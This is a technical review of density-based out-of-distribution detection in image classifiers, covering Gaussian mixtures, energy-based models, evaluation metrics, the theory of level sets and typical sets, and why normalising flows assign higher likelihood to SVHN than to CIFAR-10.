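# Gaussian mixture models and energy-based models as density estimators for out-of-distribution detection

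## What out-of-distribution detection is and how it is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution behind a machine-learning system's training data. For example, if an image classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs is shown an aeroplane, it should abstain or pass the picture to a person. An ordinary classifier can only answer "cat" or "dog", and it may do so with great confidence. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this is because the aeroplane may have the traits the network uses to separate cats from dogs, even though it looks like neither.

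In such a network, successive layers turn the image into a vector of numbers called features, usually taken from the last layer before the output. The output layer converts the features into logits, one raw number per class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. A classifier with two classes, cat and dog, therefore divides the whole probability between them for every input. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the most probable digit received an average probability of 91%. The top probability still tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, even when both are high, so they proposed it as a detection score, the number a detector compares with a threshold, and it remains a common baseline.

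A density-based detector ignores the classes and uses an estimate of how the training data are distributed over the space of possible inputs. Density is probability per unit of volume at a point. Unlike a probability, it can exceed one. For example, a variable distributed uniformly over an interval of length 0.5 has density 2 throughout that interval. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image is a point in 3,072 dimensions, where densities become extremely large or small, so in practice detectors use the logarithm of the density, called the log-likelihood.

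### Which inputs count as out-of-distribution

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different one. By this definition, a cat photographed with a new camera is OOD, which is not what most researchers want to detect. They therefore distinguish semantic shift, where new classes appear, from covariate shift, where the input changes but its label does not. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates semantic shift with a system that encounters a bicycle, a category it never learned, and covariate shift with a system deployed at night, when the categories are familiar but performance may drop. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes detecting new classes as the mainstream task, since a good classifier should normally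 handle changes in style or lighting. It makes an exception for cases such as medical imaging, where it may be right to reject any input that departs from the training conditions.

The usual benchmarks follow the mainstream view. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts a blurry image of a dog as in-distribution because it still shows a dog. This convention is awkward for a density-based detector, because the density of images doesn't show which differences matter to the label, and sensor noise can lower the density as much as a new class can.

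Zhang and colleagues also give a formal definition, which covers pairs of an input and its label. A distribution is OOD if regions with zero probability under the ID distribution can hold an arbitrarily large share of its probability. A new class always meets this condition because the ID distribution gives its label zero probability. However, the detector receives only the image. If huskies are a training class and wolves are not, wolves are OOD by this definition, but a detector may not be able to separate them from huskies that look nearly the same.

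Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the ID data, while far-OOD inputs plainly differ from it. For the cat-and-dog classifier, a wolf is near-OOD and an aeroplane is far-OOD, so the wolf is usually harder to detect.

OOD detection also differs from anomaly detection, though authors draw the distinction in different ways. Li and colleagues describe anomaly detection as looking for inputs that stand out from the other data points, which may lie in sparse regions of the training distribution itself. For example, a hairless cat is an anomaly among cat photographs but is still ID. According to Yang and colleagues, anomaly detection treats the normal data as a single group, whereas OOD detection usually starts from several classes and must not reduce the classifier's accuracy on them. A density threshold does not reliably make Li and colleagues' distinction, since it can reject both the hairless cat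 and an OOD image, such as an aeroplane, for having low density.

### The density-based recipe

The method itself is short:

1. Fit a density estimate p̂ to the ID training data.
2. Compute log p̂(x) for ID inputs held back from the fit, and choose a threshold τ that a fixed share of them, commonly 95%, reaches or exceeds.
3. Reject any new input for which log p̂(x) < τ.

No step uses OOD examples, which is much of the appeal. Lafon, Ramzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the training distribution. (Whether rejecting low density is the best possible rule depends on what one assumes about those other inputs.) Some published detectors have used OOD data for tuning. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural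 Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) tuned their softmax-based method on 1,000 images held out from each OOD dataset, then tested on the rest of the same dataset. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark instead supplies OOD tuning images whose categories do not occur in the test, which still helps detectors, but less.

The strategy of learning a density for the training inputs and expecting OOD inputs to receive low likelihood predates deep learning. Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, trace it to Bishop (1994), *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. Bishop was concerned that a network that passes its tests may still produce unreliable outputs in routine use, and that one important source of error is input that differs significantly from the training data. He related the novelty of an input to the reliability of the network's output, and tried a quantitative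 procedure for assessing novelty on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. Other researchers were developing similar methods at the time. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, grew a mixture of Gaussians to represent "normal" states of a system and used it to find epileptic seizures in a medical recording. *Detecting Novel Classes with Applications to Fault Diagnosis* combined ideas from kernel density estimation and mixture models to reject unknown classes of fault in a NASA task.

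The x in the recipe can be the raw input or features computed from it. Fitting the density to pixels keeps all the information, but the problem is very high-dimensional, and much of the density may depend on detail unrelated to the class. Most detectors attached to an existing classifier use its features instead. The network stays frozen, so the classifier's accuracy is unaffected, and the density model takes a vector of perhaps a thousand numbers as input. However, the density model can't recover information the network discarded. If training never required the network to distinguish huskies from wolves, it may map both to the same vector, and no density fitted afterwards can separate them. The features and the density can also be trained together so that the representation suits the detector. The training objective then needs some safeguard, because a network trained only to produce high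 density can do so by mapping every input, ID or not, close to a single point.

Gaussian mixture models (GMMs) and energy-based models (EBMs) can be fitted in any of these spaces, but they differ greatly in flexibility. A GMM is a weighted sum of Gaussian densities. It has comparatively few parameters and a fixed kind of shape, so it is easy to fit and its density decreases predictably far from the data. An EBM uses a neural network to assign each point an energy, with low energy meaning high density, so it can take almost any shape. It is hard to fit because its density involves an integral over the whole space that is usually impossible to compute.

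### Measuring a detector

Suppose that a detector has given log-densities to 20 ID inputs and 5 OOD inputs, here in order from most to least suspicious:

| Log-density | −12 | −10 | −9 | −7 | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 to −1 | −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | OOD | OOD | ID | OOD | ID | OOD | ID | 17 ID | OOD |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random ID input ranks as more in-distribution than a random OOD input. Here there are 20 × 5 = 100 pairs. The OOD inputs at −12 and −10 lie below all 20 ID inputs, the one at −7 lies below 19, the one at −5 below 18 and the one at −0.5 below none. This gives 77 correctly ranked pairs, so the AUROC is 0.77. Random guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold and, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note, is the same whichever group is treated as positive.

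FPR95 measures performance at a single operating point. Liang and colleagues define it as the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. The strictest threshold that accepts 19 of the 20 ID inputs is −6. It also accepts two of the five OOD inputs, those at −5 and −0.5, so FPR95 is 40%.

Papers do not agree on this definition, and the choice can change FPR95 a great deal. Zhang and colleagues label OOD inputs as the positive class, and *What Information Matters?* (2026) describes FPR95 as the rate at which the detector mistakes ID inputs for OOD. Taken literally, that means setting the threshold to catch 95% of the OOD inputs. With only five OOD inputs, the detector has to catch all of them, including the one at −0.5. It can do that only by rejecting every ID input, so the same detector now has an FPR95 of 100%.

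Average precision, often reported as the area under the precision-recall curve or AUPR, measures how many of the inputs flagged as OOD really are OOD, averaged over thresholds. To calculate it, we go through the table from the left and, at each OOD input, note what fraction of the inputs so far are OOD: 1/1, 2/2, 3/4, 4/6 and finally 5/25. The mean is 0.72. Starting from the right and counting ID inputs as the positives gives 0.86. The higher score isn't a better result, because a random ranking would score about 0.80 that way and 0.20 the other way. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their baseline on a classifier of film reviews, with product reviews as the OOD inputs. It scored 99% with ID as the positive class, where chance is 89%, and 60% with OOD as the positive class, where chance is 11%.

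Average precision also depends on how common OOD inputs are. If the table contained ten copies of each ID input, AUROC and FPR95 (in Liang and colleagues' sense) would stay the same, but average precision for OOD inputs would drop from 0.72 to 0.48, because each threshold would produce ten times as many false alarms. *What Information Matters?* therefore cautions that AUROC can be too optimistic when OOD inputs are rare, as they often are in deployment.

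### The usual test sets

A standard test uses one labelled dataset as ID and other datasets, which share no classes with it, as OOD. For small images, the ID set is usually CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes such as bird and truck, or CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images in a hundred classes. Researchers pair these with OOD sets such as SVHN (photographed house numbers), Textures (surface patterns), and LSUN and Places365 (scenes). For larger images, the ID set is ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and common OOD sets are iNaturalist (plants and animals) and Textures.

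Detection results depend on how the test datasets are prepared. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,305 pictures from Places365 because their content overlapped with CIFAR's classes. They also dropped the resized version of LSUN that Liang and colleagues had used, arguing that resizing had left obvious artefacts that made detection trivial. Near-perfect results on resized LSUN in older papers may be largely due to those artefacts.

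For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues' benchmark counts CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD, and SVHN, Textures, Places365 and MNIST's handwritten digits as far-OOD. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are subsets of the same larger collection, so their images have similar low-level features, whereas digits and textures differ from CIFAR photographs in pixel statistics as well as subject. A detector can therefore do well on far-OOD data without having captured anything about objects. For ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, Zhang and colleagues found no clear way to separate near-OOD from far-OOD by meaning, so they sorted the OOD sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. Near-OOD detection on ImageNet is therefore harder than far-OOD detection partly because of how the groups were defined.

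On CIFAR, near-OOD data can be easier to detect than far-OOD data. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, the maximum softmax probability reached an AUROC of 80.3% on near-OOD and 77.8% on far-OOD data with CIFAR-100 as ID, compared with 88.0% and 90.7% with CIFAR-10. An AUROC of 88% can still leave many errors. *AOE* (2026), which follows the same benchmark, lists an FPR95 of 48% beside that figure. At that operating point, the detector misclassifies about half of either the ID or the OOD samples, depending on how FPR95 is defined.

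Recent detectors leave no room for improvement on some of the easy dataset pairs. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results for a detector built on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the detector has an AUROC of 100.00% on MNIST digits, but an AUROC of 91.8% and an FPR95 of 37% on CIFAR-100. Comparisons between strong detectors therefore now depend largely on near-OOD data such as CIFAR-100.

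## When low density is the right test

Rejecting low-density inputs only works if OOD inputs fall where the density of the ID data is low. Let p(x) be the true density of the ID data, and let the level set L(t) = {x : p(x) ≥ t} be the points where that density is at least t. The high-density assumption is that nearly all ID inputs lie in L(t) and most OOD inputs lie outside it. We can always satisfy the first part by making t low enough, but whether the second part holds depends on data the detector has never seen.

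### Why use a level set

As in the density-based recipe, t is a quantile of the ID densities, here the one that accepts 95% of ID inputs. For example, suppose the ID data follow N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Then 95% of inputs lie between −1.96 and 1.96, and the density at both ends is 0.058, so t = 0.058. (The recipe's threshold τ is the logarithm of this, −2.84.)

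Infinitely many other sets hold 95% of the ID data, as Le Lan and Dinh (2021) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. For N(0, 1), these sets include the interval from −1.75 to 2.33, everything below 1.645, and even everything except a narrow strip around zero, where the density is highest.

The level set has a smaller volume than any of these. Any other set A with the same ID probability as L(t) leaves out part of L(t) and has to make up the lost probability with points outside L(t). Those points have density below t, while the points left out have density of at least t, so A needs more volume to hold the same probability.

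A small volume is useful if OOD inputs could be anywhere. If they are uniform between −10 and 10, the level set accepts 19.6% of them because its length is 3.92. The interval from −1.75 to 2.33 accepts 20.4%, and the rule "accept everything below 1.645" accepts 58%. No rule that accepts 95% of the ID inputs can have an FPR95 below 19.6% here.

### The best possible test

If we knew the density of the OOD inputs, q(x) = p(x|OOD), we could use it instead of assuming that they are spread evenly. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best detector rejects inputs for which the ratio q(x)/p(x) is large. No other rule catches more OOD inputs while rejecting the same share of ID inputs. The proof is the same exchange argument as above, with OOD probability in place of volume. Since ranking by the ratio is best at every threshold, it also gives the highest possible AUROC.

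When q is constant, the ratio is proportional to 1/p(x), so ranking by the ratio is the same as ranking by density. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) use this in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* to prove that density gives the best possible AUROC when OOD data are uniform. They build on Bishop, who showed that thresholding the density gives the fewest errors in this case.

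Järve and colleagues also derive a more general condition. All points with the same ID density must have the same OOD density, and the ratio of OOD density to ID density must fall as the ID density rises. For example, suppose the ID data follow N(0, 1) and the OOD data follow a normal distribution with the same mean but a standard deviation of 2. The OOD data aren't uniform, but the ratio still increases with distance from zero, so no detector can beat density, which has an AUROC of 0.70. If the OOD standard deviation is 0.5 instead, the ratio is highest at zero, where the ID density is also highest. Density then ranks the inputs in exactly the wrong order and has an AUROC of 0.30.

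The assumption that outliers are uniformly distributed is unrealistic in pixel space. An image drawn uniformly from all possible pixel values looks like static, because each value is independent of its neighbours. A perfect pixel density would therefore be the ideal detector of static, but it would not be guaranteed to detect images of house numbers or textures.

### A worse density that detects better

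Li and colleagues give an example in which ID data follow N(0, 1) and OOD data follow N(2, 1). We model the ID data with N(μ, 1), choosing the mean μ. The best model has μ = 0, which matches the ID distribution exactly.

The AUROC of this model is the probability that a randomly drawn ID input x has higher density than a randomly drawn OOD input y, that is, that |x| < |y|. This is equivalent to (y − x)(y + x) > 0. The factors y − x and y + x are independent and normal, each with mean 2 and variance 2, so each is positive with probability Φ(2/√2) = 0.921, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of N(0, 1). The product is positive if both factors are positive or both are negative, so the AUROC is 0.921² + 0.079² = 0.855.

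When μ goes to minus infinity, the model's density falls as x increases, so the detector ranks larger inputs as more anomalous. It ranks a pair correctly if x < y, which has probability 0.921. This is the best possible AUROC, because the true ratio q(x)/p(x) = exp(2x − 2) also increases with x.

The true density does worse because it does not depend on direction. With the 95% threshold, it rejects an input at −2.5, where the ID density is about 1,100 times the OOD density, and accepts one at 1.5, where the OOD density is 2.7 times the ID density.

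Other values of μ show that a bad fit does not by itself improve OOD detection. The table gives the AUROC and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model is from the true ID distribution and equals μ²/2 here.

| Mean of the model, μ | 1 | 0 | −1 | −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the ID distribution | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | ∞ |
| AUROC | 0.500 | 0.855 | 0.919 | 0.921 |

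The models with means 1 and −1 fit the ID data equally badly, but the model at 1 is useless as a detector and the one at −1 is nearly optimal. We can choose the useful error only if we know which side the OOD data lie on. If they were equally likely to be centred at 2 or at −2, the ratio would depend only on |x|, and the true density would be optimal again, with an AUROC of 0.855. The AUROC of the model with μ = −∞ would drop to 0.5. Li and colleagues find a similar conflict between fit and detection in Gaussian mixtures on ImageNet features, where it's less obvious which errors help.

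### The choice of coordinates

Density is probability per unit of volume, so it depends on the coordinates in which we measure volume. Let z = f(x), where f is a smooth, invertible map. The change-of-variables formula gives the density of z as

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |det J(x)|,

where J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f, and |det J(x)| is the factor by which f expands volume near x. Density goes up where the map squeezes points together and down where it spreads them apart. A linear map expands volume by the same factor everywhere, so rotating or rescaling the data doesn't change which inputs have the lowest density. A nonlinear map can change the ranking completely.

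For instance, applying z = Φ(x) to the example above makes the ID data uniform between 0 and 1. Their density is then 1 everywhere in that interval, so no density threshold can separate ID from OOD data. The AUROC of the true density falls from 0.855 to 0.5, even though the map is invertible and loses no information.

The ratio of OOD density to ID density stays the same because the map divides both densities by the same factor. At x = 2, the OOD density is 0.399 and the ID density is 0.054, a ratio of 7.4. After the map, they are 7.4 and 1. A detector that uses the ratio therefore still has an AUROC of 0.921.

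Ordinary image processing includes maps of this kind. Cameras, for instance, store brightness on a nonlinear scale, roughly as a power of the light intensity. If we take the square root of every value in 32 by 32 colour images with values between 0 and 1, the log-density of an image whose values are all about 0.5 rises by 1,065 relative to one whose values are all about 0.25. Each of the 3,072 values contributes 0.35 to the difference.

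### Can a perfect density model fail?

Le Lan and Dinh argue from this that even a perfect density model cannot guarantee anomaly detection. They start from the principle that, with unlimited data and model capacity, whether something is an anomaly should not depend on which invertible representation we choose. Thresholding the density violates this principle, whereas classification satisfies it because a perfect classifier can undo the change of representation and then classify as before.

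They then prove that the density at each point can be almost anything. For any continuous function s(x) that stays above some positive number, there is an invertible map that changes only one coordinate and gives the point that was at x the density s(x). The map stretches that coordinate by p(x)/s(x), which lowers the density where p(x) is greater than s(x) and raises it where p(x) is smaller.

Fixing the overall distribution, for example by learning features that follow a standard Gaussian, does not prevent this. Le Lan and Dinh also prove that in two or more dimensions, for any two points, some invertible map exchanges their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The map makes the distribution uniform, rotates a small region so that the two points swap places, and then undoes the first step. So we cannot tell which inputs will end up near the centre just from knowing that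 the features are Gaussian.

They give another example with ordinary pixel colours. About 99.9% of the pixels are shades of black, with each of their three colour values between 0 and 10. About 0.1% are white, with values between 255 and 256, and 0.01% are dark grey, with values between 10 and 11. (The paper prints the white share as 1001⁻³, but its densities require 1/1001.) The black pixels occupy a volume of 1,000 in colour space and the white ones a volume of 1, so both have a density of about 0.001. The grey pixels have a density of 0.0001. A density threshold can therefore reject the grey pixels, which look almost black, while accepting the white ones, which most people would call anomalies.

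The white pixels are rare but come from the same distribution as the black ones, so they are anomalies rather than OOD inputs in the sense used here. The example therefore doesn't show a perfect density missing OOD data. The proofs do show that density ranks inputs badly in some representations, though not that it does so in any particular one. A density ranking therefore means little until someone has justified the coordinates.

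The proofs also assume that the ID density is positive everywhere. If it is zero wherever OOD inputs occur, a perfect density model detects all of them. An invertible map can't change this, because it divides the density by a nonzero factor and zero stays zero. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) take this view in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. Deep generative models sometimes assign higher density to OOD images than to ID ones, and the paper attributes this to errors in the estimated density.

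Le Lan and Dinh accept that one could assume CIFAR-10 photographs and SVHN house numbers do not overlap, but they object that adding even slight Gaussian noise to either dataset makes its density positive everywhere. With so little noise, though, the photograph density at a house number would be tiny, and a change of coordinates would have to compress the space enormously to remove the difference in density. The square-root example shows that such compression is less far-fetched in 3,072 dimensions than it sounds. The mathematics doesn't determine how much of the failure on real images comes from the coordinates and how much from the estimate.

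### Putting the assumption into the representation

A density ratio satisfies Le Lan and Dinh's principle, and they consider it a more transparent choice. However, it requires a background distribution q to compare against. They list several options, each a guess about what OOD inputs look like, including the ID density blurred with noise, the distribution implied by a file compressor, and the density of a broader dataset that includes the ID data.

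A plain density threshold also makes such a guess. Thresholding the density of z = f(x) is equivalent to testing against OOD data that are uniform in z. In the original coordinates, these data have a density proportional to |det J(x)|, so choosing a representation amounts to choosing a background. The best reply to Le Lan and Dinh is that density can work well if the representation spreads out the OOD inputs that matter and keeps the ID inputs concentrated. For the N(0, 1) and N(2, 1) example, z = Φ(x − 2) is an ideal representation. It makes the OOD data uniform and gives the ID data the density exp(2 − 2x), which achieves the full 0.921 when thresholded.

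Järve and colleagues conjecture that a transformation making OOD data uniform always exists. Le Lan and Dinh's method for making ID data uniform would, under mild conditions, do the same for OOD data. But we would need to know the OOD distribution to apply it, and then we could simply calculate the ratio of the two densities. In practice, we hope that features learned without OOD data make the OOD data close enough to uniform.

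To test this, Järve and colleagues used a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from data, to estimate density in the feature space of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. The log-density's AUROC was 0.869 with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, and 0.731 with the datasets swapped. Both figures are well above chance but below the near-OOD averages for maximum softmax probability on the same ID sets, though those averages also include Tiny ImageNet.

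A representation can also help by discarding detail, which an invertible map cannot do. Li and colleagues imagine an ID dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, a model of the individual breeds gives a typical dog breed a hundredth of the probability of a typical cat breed, so dogs look far more suspicious than cats. If the aim is to detect other animals, the breeds don't matter, and a model of just the two categories would treat dogs and cats alike. But that model would be useless for detecting a new breed of dog, so the right amount of detail depends on what the user counts as OOD.

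### What can be learned from ID data alone

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that no method can guarantee better performance than chance without assumptions about which OOD distributions are relevant. For example, any detector does badly if the OOD inputs are distributed like the half of the ID inputs that it ranks as most in-distribution. The OOD distribution then differs from the ID distribution, but the detector's AUROC is 0.25.

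Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) use learning theory to study the problem in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They consider a family of possible pairs of ID and OOD distributions and an algorithm trained only on ID samples. Detection is learnable for the family if the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest achievable error as the sample grows, at a rate that holds for every pair.

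OOD detection isn't learnable for the family of all pairs of ID and OOD distributions, because some pairs overlap. A detector can avoid every mistake on ID inputs by accepting everything, or every mistake on OOD inputs by rejecting everything, but it can't do both when the distributions overlap. The best compromise depends on how common OOD inputs are in the overlap, and the ID sample contains no information about that. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves a similar impossibility for AUROC.

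Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detection is unlearnable if the detector comes from a family of limited complexity, which includes most neural networks of a fixed size, and if detectors in that family can accept infinitely many points. They find that detection is learnable when the set of possible inputs is finite and the family is flexible enough. The set of possible digital images is finite, but there are about 10^7,398 possible 32 by 32 colour images with 256 levels per value, so this result offers little practical reassurance. They conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work universally.

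Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) obtained more positive results in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* by relaxing the definition so that the required sample size can depend on the ID distribution, rather than being the same for the whole family. Even then, non-overlapping ID and OOD distributions are not enough to guarantee learnability. If a share α of the test inputs is OOD, every algorithm has an expected error of at least α(1 − α) on some pair of such distributions. For α = 10%, this is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error from accepting every input.

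Further assumptions make detection possible. The table summarises their results for distributions that do not overlap:

| Additional assumption | Learnable if the sample size may depend on the distribution | Learnable with one sample size for all |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A known minimum gap between ID and OOD inputs | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a known maximum diameter |
| ID or OOD density is smooth to a known degree | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a known maximum diameter |
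| Convex ID region, in two or more dimensions | No | No |
| Convex ID region and ID data that have a density | Yes | No |

If the gap is known, the algorithm accepts every point within that distance of a training input. If the ID region is convex, the algorithm accepts the convex hull of the training inputs, which is the smallest convex set that contains them. The convex hull method can fail if nearly all the ID data lie exactly on a circle, because the hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners. Requiring the ID data to have a density rules this out, since a density can't place positive probability on a curve with no area.

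The smoothness result applies most directly to density-based detectors. Garov and Chaudhuri assume that the ID density is Hölder continuous, meaning |p(x) − p(y)| ≤ C|x − y|^γ for known constants C and γ. The ID density is zero at every OOD input because the distributions do not overlap, so a point at distance d from an OOD input has an ID density of at most C·d^γ. Every point with p(x) ≥ t is therefore at least (t/C)^(1/γ) away from the nearest OOD input, and the level set L(t) contains no OOD inputs. As the sample grows and the density estimate improves, the algorithm can lower t until it accepts nearly all ID inputs.

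Here the high-density assumption follows from smoothness and a lack of overlap, even if the OOD data isn't uniform. But we have to know C and γ in advance, and a nonlinear change of coordinates can alter both or make the density discontinuous. The result also doesn't help distinguish wolves from huskies that have identical features, because their distributions overlap.

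## High density and typical data in high dimensions

A density threshold accepts every input whose density is high enough, including inputs at the density's peak. In one or two dimensions this does little harm, because much of the data lies near the peak. In thousands of dimensions almost none of the data lies there, and an input can have a far higher density than any training example without resembling one.

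### Where the probability of a Gaussian lies

A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR image, has independent coordinates that each follow N(0, 1). A sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 3,072 squared coordinates, each with mean 1. The distance is therefore about √3072 ≈ 55.4, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The chance of a sample landing within 50 of the origin is less than one in ten trillion.

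The density is nevertheless highest at the origin. The log-density at x is −(3072/2) log 2π − ‖x‖²/2, where ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin, and the last term is about −1,536 for a typical sample. The log-density at the origin is therefore about 1,536 nats (units of natural logarithm) higher than at a typical sample, while the log-densities of samples have a standard deviation of only about 39 nats.

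Samples rarely fall near the origin because there is so little volume there. The volume of a thin shell of radius r is proportional to r^3071, and the density is proportional to exp(−r²/2). The probability that a sample falls in the shell is proportional to their product, which peaks at r = √3071 ≈ 55.4. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but no sample looks like it.

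The shell is an example of a typical set. The entropy H of a distribution is the average of −log p(x) over its samples, and x is typical if −log p(x) is within some small ε of H. For the standard Gaussian in d dimensions, this means ½|d − ‖x‖²| ≤ ε, which excludes points too close to the origin or too far from it. The general definition averages −log p over a sequence of N inputs, and for large enough N the typical set has probability above 1 − ε.

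This is consistent with the earlier result that a level set has the smallest volume of any set with the same probability. The level set that holds 95% of the Gaussian's probability is a ball of radius 56.6, which includes the origin. But less than 10⁻⁶² of the ball's volume lies within a distance of 54 from the origin, so accepting that region would admit practically no uniformly distributed OOD inputs.

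Density is a poor OOD score when the OOD inputs are concentrated where the density is higher than at typical ID inputs. Suppose the OOD inputs follow a Gaussian with the same mean as the ID data and a standard deviation of 0.95. In one dimension, scoring inputs by the true ID density gives an AUROC of 0.48, close to chance. In 3,072 dimensions, the OOD inputs lie about 52.7 from the origin, and the AUROC drops to 0.002 because nearly all of them have a higher density than nearly all ID inputs.

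### House numbers under a model of photographs

Something similar happens with real images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow, a normalising flow, on several image datasets. A normalising flow is an invertible network that maps each image to a latent vector, usually modelled as standard Gaussian noise, and calculates the image's density with the change-of-variables formula. The results below are in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ of the density, divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower number means a higher density.

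| Glow trained on | ID test images | OOD test images | The same OOD images under a Glow trained on their own dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) | 1.262 |

The model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs thus assigns a higher likelihood to SVHN house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. The difference of 1.075 bits per dimension comes to about 3,300 bits per image. The whole histogram of SVHN likelihoods is shifted upwards, so outliers don't explain the difference.

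The reversal also occurred with PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the preceding ones, and with a variational autoencoder, which models images through a latent code. Glow models trained on CelebA's photographs of celebrities or on ImageNet also assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN than to images from their own datasets, but a Glow model trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10. The reversal occurred throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it.

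Newer flows still have this problem. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) used a continuous normalising flow, which moves images gradually to noise by solving a differential equation. The flow's log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.105 with CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, and 0.980 with the datasets swapped. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.026 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN with a residual flow, another recent architecture. The two low AUROCs mean that log-likelihood separates the datasets well but usually ranks OOD images above ID images.

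A flow's log-likelihood is the log-density of the latent vector plus a term for how much the map expands volume. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the latent vectors of SVHN images had slightly lower densities than those of CIFAR-10 images, as one would hope, but the volume term outweighed this difference. They then trained a version of Glow whose volume term was the same for every image, and SVHN still had the higher likelihood.

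For these constant-volume flows, they explain the difference by the location and variance of the data and the curvature of the model's log-density. Near the ID mean, the log-density is approximately a downward-curving parabola in each direction. OOD images with the same mean but a smaller variance are closer to the top of the parabola on average, so their average log-density is higher by half the curvature times the difference in variance, summed over all directions. In the Gaussian example, the curvature is 1 and the variances are 1 and 0.9025, so the OOD inputs gain about 3,072 × 0.0975/2 = 150 nats. On this account, SVHN images have a higher likelihood because they vary less around a similar mean.

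### Competing explanations

Kim and Yoon start from a more general identity, which they take from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2022). If P is the ID distribution, Q the OOD distribution and p the model, then the average log-likelihood of ID inputs minus that of OOD inputs is

KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P),

where the KL divergences measure how badly the model fits each distribution. The reversal occurs when the OOD data have so much less entropy than the ID data that this outweighs the model's worse fit to them.

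If we use each model's result on its own dataset in the table above as a rough estimate of that dataset's entropy, SVHN has 1.41 bits per dimension less entropy than CIFAR-10. Encoding SVHN with the CIFAR-10 model takes only 0.33 bits per dimension more than encoding it with SVHN's own model. The difference between these numbers is the observed gap of 1.08 between the CIFAR-10 model's results on the two datasets. The CIFAR-10 model therefore fits SVHN badly, by about 1,000 bits per image, but SVHN images are so much simpler than CIFAR-10 images that their likelihood is still higher.

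Several researchers therefore attribute the failure to low-level image statistics. Bomatter and colleagues report that Serrà and colleagues (2020) found a strong correlation between an image's likelihood and its complexity, measured for instance by the size of its PNG file. Ren and colleagues (2019) separate an image's meaningful content from its background statistics, which can dominate the likelihood. Kirichenko and colleagues (2020) trace the failure of flows such as Glow to their coupling layers, and propose changes to those layers. Coupling layers can't be the whole explanation, since PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder show the same reversal and don't rely on them.

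The evidence for a complexity effect is strong. Bomatter and colleagues compared clean CIFAR-10 images with corrupted ones showing the same objects. The likelihood's AUROC for detecting the corruption was 1.00 for Gaussian noise but 0.20 for Gaussian blur and 0.19 for changes in contrast. Blurring a photograph makes it simpler and usually raises its likelihood. Kim and Yoon made SVHN images more complex by adding Gaussian noise. The AUROC approached 1 once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01, or 2.6 grey levels out of 256, a level that hardly changes what the image shows.

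Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath instead blame estimation error. If photographs and house numbers don't overlap, KL(Q‖p) in the identity above is infinite for a perfect model, whatever the entropies. Bomatter and colleagues later cite them for blaming estimation error, while Kim and Yoon cite them for showing that even a perfect density can fail. The two conclusions seem opposed but are compatible, because a perfect density can fail when the distributions overlap.

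Some of the results depend on the model. Glow trained on FashionMNIST assigned higher likelihoods to MNIST, but the residual flow that Kim and Yoon trained on FashionMNIST had an AUROC of 0.880 against MNIST. Kim and Yoon also resized the images, so the model may not account for all of the difference.

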